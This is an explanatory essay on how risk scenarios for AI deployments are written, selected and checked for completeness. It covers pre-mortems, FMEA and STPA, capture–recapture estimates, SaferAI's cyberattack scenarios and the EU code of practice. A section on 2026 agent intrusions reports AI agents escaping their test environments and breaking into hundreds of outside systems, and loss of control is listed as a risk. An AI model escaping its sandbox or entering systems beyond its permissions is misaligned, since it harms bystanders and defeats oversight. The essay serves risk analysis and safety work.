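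Multiplication is a useful check. Suppose the overdose in the children's ward requires five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Because each step sounds likely, the whole story may feel about as likely as a single step, but it would happen only about one time in three. For the whole story to have an 80 per cent chance, each step would need a chance of almost 96 per cent. Leaving steps out of the text doesn't make the scenario more likely, because the harm still requires them.

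### How descriptions change estimates

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory in 1994 that covers both the pruned tree and the forecasters. According to their support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

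P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also holds that a broad description usually has less support than the parts it covers:

s("natural causes") ≤ s("heart disease") + s("cancer") + s("other natural causes")

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chances of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. On average, the students put natural causes at 58 per cent, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73 per cent.

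More than 90 per cent of American deaths have natural causes, so listing the parts of that category brought estimates closer to the truth. For unnatural causes, it moved them further away. The students estimated these at 32 per cent as a single category, which was already far too high, and at 53 per cent in parts. Splitting a category raises the estimate whether or not the original was too low.

Untypical examples can also make a category seem less likely. Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged "disease" a less likely cause of death when the question listed untypical examples, such as cirrhosis, followed by "any other disease". A hospital that illustrates "software errors" with two bizarre cases might therefore lower the likelihood ratings for the whole category.

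Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new information. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. A second experiment, on a college football team's season, gave a similar result. In 1985, however, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse. People who tried to imagine having a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it.

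Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tells an audience every way in which radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed, and explains why each is improbable. The audience may leave more worried than it came, because it had no idea that so many things could go wrong. For AI, the reversal that Sherman and colleagues found, in which imagining something hard to picture makes it seem less likely, may matter just as much. A fake video of a politician is easy to picture and a gradual loss of human skills is hard, so a workshop that spends an afternoon imagining both could push their likelihood ratings further apart.

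So it seems unwise to let people rate a scenario right after they have spent hours writing it. A separate group could rate all the scenarios instead, spending the same few minutes on each.

### How both errors can occur at once

People overrate the scenarios described to them and underrate the rest of what could go wrong. A described scenario brings images and reasons to mind, while "everything else" brings hardly any, although it may contain hundreds of routes to harm. If a hospital faces 20 unlisted and independent routes to injury, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing one this year, no single route would look alarming, but the chance that at least one causes an injury is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

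The errors can partly cancel out, so correcting only one of them is risky. The figures in this example are invented, and the rows can be added because we assume that the written scenario and the other routes never cause an injury in the same year.

| | Real chance | Team's estimate | After correcting only the written scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written scenario | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Everything else | 9% | 2% | 2% |
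| Total | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps is right to reduce the 4 per cent to 1. But this lowers a total that was already too low, leaving it at less than a third of the real figure. If the team instead raises "everything else" to 9 per cent and leaves the story at 4, the total is 13 per cent, and the team may spend too much of its budget on the one accident that somebody described well.

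### Writing alone and asking about gaps

The simplest remedy is to have people write before they talk, as in the silent stage of the nominal group technique. The evidence for this is fairly good. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, cited in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), found that people who brainstorm in groups produce fewer unique ideas than people who brainstorm individually. One likely reason is that people in a group have to wait their turn to speak.

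Another remedy is to add prompts for categories that people tend to forget. This may help, since in the car experiment a heading alone was enough to make people count a branch properly. Slovic and colleagues list six ways experts have overlooked routes to disaster, and each can become a question for the people writing scenarios for the dosing assistant.

| What experts overlooked | Past case | Question for the hospital |
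|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island reactor repeatedly misdiagnosed its problems | What if the pharmacist misunderstands the alarm? |
| Limits of current science | Farmers used the pesticide DDT widely before anyone had considered its side effects | Which groups of patients has nobody tested the assistant on? |
| How the parts work together | A loss of pressure in the DC-10's cargo hold destroyed vital controls | What else fails when the record system goes down? |
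| Slow, cumulative harm | Acid rain from coal plants damaged ecosystems before people noticed | What if every dose is slightly too high for years? |
| How people respond to a safeguard | Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains | Will nurses check less because there is an alarm? |
| One cause that disables several safeguards | A single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant | Which checks rely on the same recorded weight? |

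A set of prompts also has gaps, though. These questions draw on lessons from reactors, aircraft, dams and pollution, and none of them would lead anyone to think of AI agents attacking a bystander's website during a safety test. The form still needs a line for "other", and raters need a reminder that this category includes possibilities they haven't thought of.

### Imagining that the harm has already happened

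In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007, *Harvard Business Review*) describes the procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes independently writing down possible reasons, including ones that would normally be impolite to mention. The leader then collects reasons from each person in turn, as in the nominal group technique, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

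In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing during a long planning meeting pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. A hospital could use the same exercise a month before it switches on the dosing assistant, with a patient's death as the imagined failure.

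The method owes much of its reputation to Klein's claim that, in a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, imagining that an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins shows in *The premortem* that this overstates the result. People who treated the outcome as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who treated it as possible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10 and the extra three are all far-fetched, the longer list is no more useful.

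Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff that gives better evidence on quality. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams held a pre-mortem and the others brainstormed. Senior academics, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both, and were better at finding the serious surprises in the historical case behind the exercise. The experiment covered only one plan and one set of professionals, but its participants and outcome are much closer to scenario writing than those of most of these studies.

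Most other experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues gave 178 students a plan for a lockdown during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Keysor and colleagues had 53 students review a university's plan for responding to a security breach, and confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. They found no significant difference in confidence between students who worked alone and those who worked in groups, in a comparison of 43 students. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that anybody has found the right reason for doubt.

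*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, but it also made people more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It didn't affect whether they acted to improve their results. In a hospital, staff might write that the supplier changed the model without notice but leave out that they had switched off an alarm. The session leader could ask for at least one reason that involves a decision by someone in the room.

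People don't always act on the problems they identify. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were about games being too complex, but few teams simplified their designs.

The pre-mortem asks people to imagine an outcome vividly and as certain, which, given Carroll's experiments, is likely to make the outcome seem more probable to them. This does no harm while a team is collecting causes, but it is a reason to leave the probability estimates to another day or to other people.

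### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In October 2026 Stephen Casper and colleagues applied the pre-mortem to public policy. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper sets the threshold for a major event at over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion. He expects such an event to involve either a model that anyone can download or a poorly safeguarded one that its developer controls.

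This is a written analysis, so the experiments with teams are only indirect evidence for its value, but it avoids the problem that Gandhi found because its question is about decisions that companies and governments can change. The predictions are also useful because later events can prove them wrong. The two scenarios need more careful reading, because each describes one detailed route to an attack, and a reader may find that route more likely than the much broader event in the title.

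The choice of event leaves out some branches. A Breaking Defense (2026) opinion piece published a month earlier urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorism as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the result of the car experiment applies here, people who have just read about cyber, biological and chemical attacks will give conventional ones too little weight. At the same time, people may overrate the dramatic cases. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the criticism that claims in this field often rest on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use. It predicts that terrorists will adopt AI gradually, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

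### From students and cars to AI specialists

None of these experiments tested AI specialists, and there are reasons to expect them to do better than students. In a later study of pruned fault trees, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing. A real assessment also takes weeks and the team can consult records and colleagues, whereas the students had only a sheet of paper and no stake in the answer.

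AI specialists, however, lack the quick feedback that mechanics get. A mechanic who suspects the battery finds out within the hour, and over 15 years that happens thousands of times. Somebody who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years gets no such correction. In that respect, AI specialists are closer to the seven internationally known geotechnical engineers in another study that Slovic and colleagues describe. The engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of including the true height. None of the seven ranges included it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven ranges missing would have been about 1 in 128.

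The Reactor Safety Study, a professional project that cost millions of dollars, also understated its uncertainty, according to an official review in 1978, but the review could not say by how much. AI teams likewise can't use the experiments on cars to work out how much they have understated. The mechanics should have given "other" about twice the share they did, and the students roughly three times. A hospital can't use either figure to decide how much to add to its own "other" row, because the correct answer depended on which branches the researchers had removed, and the hospital doesn't know which of its branches are missing.

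## Tests of how much a scenario set has missed

Nobody has a complete fault tree for the hospital's dosing assistant, so a team there has to look for omissions indirectly. The team can have a second group analyse the same system, use the overlap between the two groups' scenarios to estimate how many both missed, or compare old scenarios with what later happened.

There is little evidence on how well these checks work. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, remarked that critics often called risk analyses incomplete, although few had evaluated the methods scientifically. Most existing studies concern chemical plants, vehicles and hospital wards.

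*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) defines completeness as either the share of the sources of risk that an analysis finds or the share of the expected loss that it covers. If a hospital lists 19 of the 20 ways its patients can get a wrong dose and leaves out the one that causes half of the injuries, it has found 95 per cent of the sources but only half of the risk. Almost all published tests count sources, because that is much easier.

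### One system, two analyses

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. FMEA, which goes through the parts one at a time, found 21 hazards. STPA, which looks at control and feedback, found 22. Only 13 hazards were on both lists, so the two methods together found 30 different hazards.

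In Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, FMEA missed nine of the 22 hazards that STPA found, and STPA missed eight of FMEA's 21. They conclude that the methods deliver similar results, but a carmaker that used only one would have found at most 73 per cent of the hazards that the two found together. The choice of method may not explain the whole difference, since one member of the team carried out the STPA analysis and another analyst might have produced a different list with the same method.

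Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, more carefully separated the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. They had three groups, 21 students in total, analyse a train door, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on a different system each time. The students wrote safety requirements for the software, such as what it must do when a sensor signal is missing.

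On average, STPA produced 44 per cent of the requirements, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent. Because these shares add up to 100 per cent, either no two techniques ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each technique. The figures therefore don't measure how much each technique missed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also sorted the requirements into types, which gives a more useful measure of what each technique missed. STPA, the most productive technique, missed 30 per cent of the types, FMEA 40 per cent and fault trees 70 per cent. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The students had little experience of safety analysis.

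Taylor and colleagues followed a methanol distillation unit from design to commissioning, the first trial runs of the finished plant. They worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and Grindsted Products, the chemical company building the unit. The team began with a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a group goes through every vessel and pipe and asks what would happen if the pressure, temperature, level or flow were wrong. Next, it went through the operating instructions and asked what would happen at each step if the operator acted too early, used the wrong valve or forgot the step. Finally, it used a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports and carried out safety checks on the finished plant.

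The team counted about 200 significant sources of hazard identifiable from the diagrams. During commissioning it found about 20 more that no diagram could have revealed, such as a neatly installed drain that would have sent a jet of hot water against a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. The desk analyses were therefore roughly 90 per cent complete (200/220 ≈ 0.91).

One problem found at start-up was much more serious. A single fault in the control electronics could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed this during design, but its note was ambiguous and nobody solved the problem completely. Comparing lists would not have revealed this failure, because the team had listed the hazard.

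The 90 per cent figure is correct only if the team had found every hazard by then; any that appeared later would lower it. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after commissioning and warned that only several years of operation could show how well the analysis had worked.

Their work also shows why a second team may not help. The HAZOP team overlooked many cases in which somebody opened a valve by mistake or forgot a step and left it open. The operating instructions did not exist yet, so the team had no basis for considering such errors. A second team with the same drawings would probably have missed them too.

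Teams seem to agree more on what the hazards are than on how they arise. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises experiments in which Suokas had several people or teams carry out a HAZOP of the same system. In one of three studies, every analyst found the same hazards. When Suokas also counted the events and standing conditions that could lead to an accident, an analyst's share of everything found fell to as little as half. This matters for scenario writers because a scenario consists largely of such events. More experienced analysts did not reliably find more hazards, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest.

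### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many fish in the next catch carry a mark. The method is called capture–recapture, and analysts can use it on scenarios. Suppose two teams at the hospital work separately. Team A writes 40 scenarios, team B writes 30, and 24 are on both lists. Team B has found 24 of team A's 40, or 60 per cent. If it has also found 60 per cent of all the scenarios there are, its 30 imply a total of 50:

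N = (A × B) / both = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the teams have 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different scenarios, so about four are still missing.

Caseley and colleagues used this two-list version on a British defence project in which two companies were competing for a contract. Both companies worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and each kept a list of hazards. One independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment, and another, who had not seen those results, compared them at the end. The halfway figures here leave out some optional features that the project later abandoned.

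| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated to be missing | 11.5 | 0.9 |

Caseley and colleagues take the change as a sign that the analysis had matured, and it probably had. But the estimated total at the end is lower than the number of hazards the companies had already found halfway through. Design changes may have removed some hazards, and the companies may have merged others. The two auditors may also have differed on what counts as the same hazard. The estimate of less than one missing hazard is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than it appears.

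Matching two lists takes considerable judgement. The auditor treated one company's "exposure to excessive noise" and the other's "high audible noise level" as the same hazard, although noise can also reveal a position to the enemy. One company listed stress, poor training and poor manuals, while the other listed only "human error". Other entries had no counterpart. One company had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation, both of which seem obvious in hindsight.

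The estimate depends heavily on these decisions. If a strict reader finds only 20 matches between the hospital's two lists, the formula gives a total of 60, with ten scenarios missing. If a generous reader finds 28, it gives a total of 43, with one missing. The hospital could ask two people to match the lists independently and report both results.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that finding a scenario is no more likely for team B when team A has found it too. In practice, some scenarios are easy and both teams find them. Suppose there are really 100 scenarios, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Each team then finds about 50 scenarios (45 easy and five hard). The expected overlap is:

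50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.1² = 40.5 + 0.5 = 41

The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The teams have found 59 different scenarios between them, so they conclude that two are missing, when 41 actually are.

In general, let p be the average chance that team A finds a scenario, q the average chance for team B, and c the covariance between the two chances, which is positive when the same scenarios tend to be easy for both. If N is the true total, the estimate comes out at about:

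N × pq / (pq + c)

In the example, p and q are both 0.5 and c is 0.16, which gives 61 again. The estimate is right only when c is zero. Shared training, checklists and sources all raise c. Both companies in the defence project used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. The same problem arises when two analysts read the same incident database or when one language model writes both lists.

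Figures from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that runs HAZOPs at chemical plants, illustrate how far the estimate can go wrong. It says it has had equivalent expert teams study the same unit at several sites. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80 per cent and that each team missed 5 per cent of the major scenarios the other found. It gives no data or method for the figures, so they deserve little weight on their own. If the teams' omissions were independent, both teams would miss only 0.05 × 0.05 of the major scenarios, or one in 400.

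But the same consultancy says more than 80 per cent of the HAZOPs it has audited fail to cover start-up, shutdown and other non-routine operations properly, and that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during these operations. Two teams that both skip them could agree almost perfectly and still miss most major accidents.

The estimate can also be too high. If pharmacists write one list and software engineers the other, each group may find hazards the other overlooks, so the overlap will be small and the estimated total inflated. For the collision-avoidance system, the formula gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards, six more than the 30 on the lists. FMEA and STPA are designed to find different kinds of hazards, which raises this estimate, while obvious hazards that both methods catch lower it. The counts don't show which effect is larger.

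The formula leaves out any scenario that neither team could have found. If nobody on either team has seen the pharmacy shelf, the look-alike vials will be missing from both the lists and the estimate. The result is therefore best read as a minimum. An estimate of four missing scenarios is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that the lists are complete.

### Checking old lists against real events

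Comparing a scenario set with reported incidents can show what it missed without needing a second team. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams of hospital staff in England use FMEA to list what could go wrong when wards give the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the nine they had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the reports.

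All 22 incidents had happened before the teams met in 2009, and the reports were in the hospitals' own database. The teams could have filled the largest gap in their lists by searching that database for an afternoon. A senior doctor who read the finished lists noticed that they also left out other failures, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank and judged which of the contributing causes four standard methods would have identified. They judged that the methods would have identified 55 per cent of the causes overall. The share was 66 per cent for causes in the physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and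 information. These judgements may be too favourable to the methods because the people making them knew what had happened.

In the incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues analysed, the primary failure was usually in how people deployed, governed or relied on the system. If the Finnish result carries over to AI, the usual methods do worst on the kinds of failure that most often lead to AI incidents.

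### The agent intrusions of 2026

According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google left their test environments in 2026 and broke into hundreds of computer systems run by companies and governments in Australia and the United States. These events are a good test of scenarios published earlier because they were both serious and unlike anything in incident records from a few years before.

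Reviewers have to define a match before reading the old scenarios, because almost any text about AI and hacking looks like a prediction in hindsight. A reasonable rule would require four elements: an AI agent acts on its own, nobody has told it to attack the target organisation, the barrier around its working environment fails, and it enters someone else's system. A scenario with all four is a match, and one with two or three is a partial match. A heading that is just broad enough to cover the event does not count.

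The nine cyberattack scenarios that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 fail this test. They include break-ins to other people's networks, but each attack begins with a human attacker who uses AI as a tool. The study was explicitly about misuse, so the omission is not a mistake. However, a company that had adopted the nine scenarios as its complete list of AI cyber risks would have missed the risk of an agent breaking out of a test.

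By contrast, the intrusions fit easily under two of the AI Risk Repository's December 2025 headings, "dangerous capabilities" and "security vulnerabilities and attacks", and arguably under a third, "AI pursuing its own goals against human ones". Under a loose rule, these count as three predictions. Under the stricter rule, none counts, because no heading specifies what the agent was doing or which barrier failed. Some of the repository's 1,725 individual entries may come closer, and a full test would check each one for the same four elements.

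A broad heading matches so easily that the match has little value as evidence. One way to measure the value is to divide the chance of a match if the authors really foresaw the danger by the chance of a match if they did not:

value of a match = P(match, if foreseen) / P(match, if not foreseen)

The heading "dangerous capabilities" would match some event in almost any year, whether or not the team that wrote it understood the danger. If the chance of a match is 99 per cent for a team that understood and 97 per cent for one that did not, the ratio is about 1.02, and the match is almost no evidence of understanding. A scenario in which an agent leaves a test and enters a stranger's network might have had a 30 per cent chance of appearing on the list of a team that understood the danger and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, which would give a match a ratio of 30.

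A team can check how it matches scenarios to incidents by mixing real incidents with invented ones and asking people who don't know which are which to do the matching. If they match the invented incidents as often as the real ones, the scenarios are too vague to test. The method also reduces hindsight bias, which was a problem in the back-test of Polyscene.

### Scenarios that have not happened

A scenario can be plausible even if it has not happened yet. If it has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.98⁵) of not happening in five years. Five years without it is therefore the expected result and gives a team little reason to delete it.

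A whole set of scenarios is easier to test than a single one if the team has given each scenario a probability. Among 50 independent scenarios that each have a 2 per cent chance per year, about five should happen within five years. The chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁵⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Five years without a single event would therefore be good evidence that the probabilities were too high, but it would not show that any of the scenarios were implausible.

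Scenarios that a team rejected as too distant need a separate check, because the events they describe may happen sooner than expected. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

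Suppose that in early 2025 the hospital excluded a scenario in which an assistant edits hundreds of patient records overnight, because experts did not expect agents to work unattended for that long until 2029. Todd's result suggests that the hospital should revisit that decision now. The hospital would have done better to record the ability the scenario required, such as working for eight hours without supervision, instead of a date. Someone could then reopen the scenario as soon as a model had that ability.

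The result is weaker evidence of how soon harm will follow. The predictions Todd scored include benchmark results and company revenue, and a model can have a dangerous ability for years before anyone is hurt. The forecasts also cover the same 18 months, so one unexpectedly fast period could have made nearly all of them too slow. Multiplying every probability in a risk assessment by some factor because of this record would be a mistake.

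### Complete relative to what?

None of these tests can prove that a set is complete. Two teams can overlook the same kinds of scenario, the overlap formula cannot count what neither team could find, and later events reveal only harms that have happened and been noticed. Some engineers conclude that completeness is impossible. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, finds this odd because he thinks any decent method has a test of whether an analysis is complete relative to something.

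At the Danish plant, for example, Taylor and colleagues reasoned that an operator can get a step wrong in only a limited number of ways, and they listed ten, such as acting too early, too late, too much, on the wrong object or not at all. The operating procedure had 15 steps, which makes 150 combinations. A reviewer can check whether the team considered all of them, and the hospital could apply the same check to each step in giving a dose. The Danish team still missed one dangerous action because it had listed the steps of normal operation but not those an operator takes to recover from a problem.

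A team can list every account, network and tool that an AI agent can reach, and check whether the scenario set includes at least one scenario for each. Listing the agent's steps in advance is impossible, because the agent can write and run programs that nobody has seen before.

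## How scenarios are chosen for assessment

If a team writes a scenario for every tool an AI agent can reach, or for every combination of attacker and target, it soon has more scenarios than it can assess. For SaferAI's study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started from 560 possible combinations, modelled nine scenarios and published their selection rules.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

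Each combination consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For attackers, the team used a five-level scale from RAND that runs from hobbyists (level 1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). For targets, it used the sectors that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as critical infrastructure, of which there are 16. The types of attack came from the Google DeepMind study of AI use in cyberattacks, which has seven, including phishing and malware. Murray and colleagues give only the total, but it matches these three lists:

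5 × 16 × 7 = 560

For the study, Murray and colleagues merged the list of sectors into four groups of similar targets. They replaced the list of attack types with fuller sequences of steps, because a type such as phishing is only one step in an attack. They then matched attackers with targets, added attacks to each pair and ended with nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fake business emails |
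| Level 2 | The same | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| Level 2 | The same | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Level 3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| Level 3 | The same, small companies | Ransomware |
| Level 3 | The same, large companies | Ransomware |
| Level 4 | Critical infrastructure, small facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls |
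| Level 4 | Critical infrastructure, large facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| Level 5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage |

Because of these changes, a single scenario can cover several of the original 560 cells. One ransomware scenario, for example, stands for attacks on banks, clinics, shops and software firms. It would therefore be misleading to say that the team assessed 1.6 per cent of the possibilities because it assessed nine scenarios.

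Five levels of attacker and four groups of targets make 20 possible pairs, and the nine scenarios cover five of them. Each level of attacker appears with only one group, so no scenario has a level 5 attack on a power grid, for example. The fourth group, transport and emergency services, does not appear. CISA's list also includes dams, nuclear facilities, and food and agriculture, which are not named in any of the four groups.

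### What the rules can remove by mistake

The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past. This is a sensible way to find most of next year's losses, but it makes the team less likely to choose attacks that only AI makes possible or that are rarely recorded. As a safeguard, the team's general method includes adding a few novel elements and asking which attacks were impossible before AI. The rules in the cyberattack report do not include that question, and all nine scenarios begin with a human attacker.

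The team also removed scenarios it considered unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. Hobbyists generally can't do this without AI, but an assessment of AI risk ought to examine whether they can do it with AI. To guard against missing such changes, the team included two pairs of scenarios in which the same kind of attacker goes after small and large targets. If AI makes well-defended targets easier to reach, attacks on the large ones should increase.

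In the ransomware pair, the model showed more attackers targeting small companies but little change for large ones. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones. The attacker stays the same within each pair, so these comparisons can't show what a hobbyist could do. Murray and colleagues explain that such a scenario is hard to model because the current number of attacks is zero, and a multiple of zero is still zero.

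Another rule kept only scenarios in which the team expected AI to help attackers noticeably. This keeps the study focused on AI, but it relies on a guess about the quantity the study sets out to estimate. In the finished models, the AI of 2025 increased risk in only seven of the nine scenarios. If the guess was wrong, or at least premature, for two of the chosen scenarios, it was probably wrong for some of the rejected ones too, but nobody modelled those. The team reduced the chance of wrongly rejecting a scenario by defining help broadly. It was enough that AI might raise the success rate of attacks, increase their number or bring better-defended targets within reach.

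Finally, the team removed scenarios that closely resembled others. Attacks that are almost identical for the attacker can still affect victims very differently. For example, ransomware may enter a clinic and an accountancy firm through the same software flaw, but only the clinic has patients waiting for medicine. Such differences are easy to miss because the team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, although it noted that cyberattacks can kill people. It did keep the pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the target.

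Four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds helped develop the list over several rounds, but the report doesn't record which scenarios they added or removed.

### Preferring what a test can measure

Unwritten factors also influence which scenarios are chosen, such as how easily a harm can be measured. Murray and colleagues began with cyberattacks partly because the field is suited to quantitative analysis.

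The researchers needed benchmarks to connect an AI model's abilities with the risk. They examined about two dozen and rejected most, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for scoring. They used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair.

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, which is the main skill in the phishing scenario. The team kept the scenario, estimated the effect of AI from the hacking tasks, and lists this as a limitation. This seems the right choice, because the set would otherwise lack one of the most common kinds of attack, and readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain.

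Benchmarks also stop being useful once models solve nearly all the tasks (saturation). In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60 per cent, while the best result on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so Cybench very probably no longer distinguishes between them, and BountyBench may also be close to saturation.

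To prepare for AI systems that solve an entire benchmark, Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from a system that can reliably do every task in it. That is the highest level in their model, so two systems that both solve every task receive the same estimate, even if one is far more capable. A team that chose a scenario because a good test existed may therefore lose that advantage within a year or two, while the scenarios it rejected for lack of a test remain unassessed.

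### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can fulfil these duties by following a code of practice, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show compliance by other means. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

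The code's rules on choosing risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that follows it must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

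The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using sources such as incidents and near misses. The chapter's examples include discrimination, privacy, mental health, democratic processes, the environment and the concentration of power. From this longer list, the company keeps the risks that are "systemic", which must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The child's overdose in the hospital would probably not qualify, because a much older model could also misread a weight.

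The company must write scenarios for every risk it keeps, but the chapter requires only an "appropriate" number and level of detail. The four named risks are compulsory and the others depend on the company's own analysis, so a company short of time has a reason to stop at four. Research can be limited in the same way. Murray and colleagues designed their method for the four named risks and do not claim that it works for others, such as bias.

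The code also favours what companies can measure. For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels of model capability and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

The choice of scenarios also affects how a company later tests a model for dangerous abilities. Its testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out those abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenarios. A company whose scenarios include only hobbyists could therefore test less thoroughly than one whose scenarios include state attackers.

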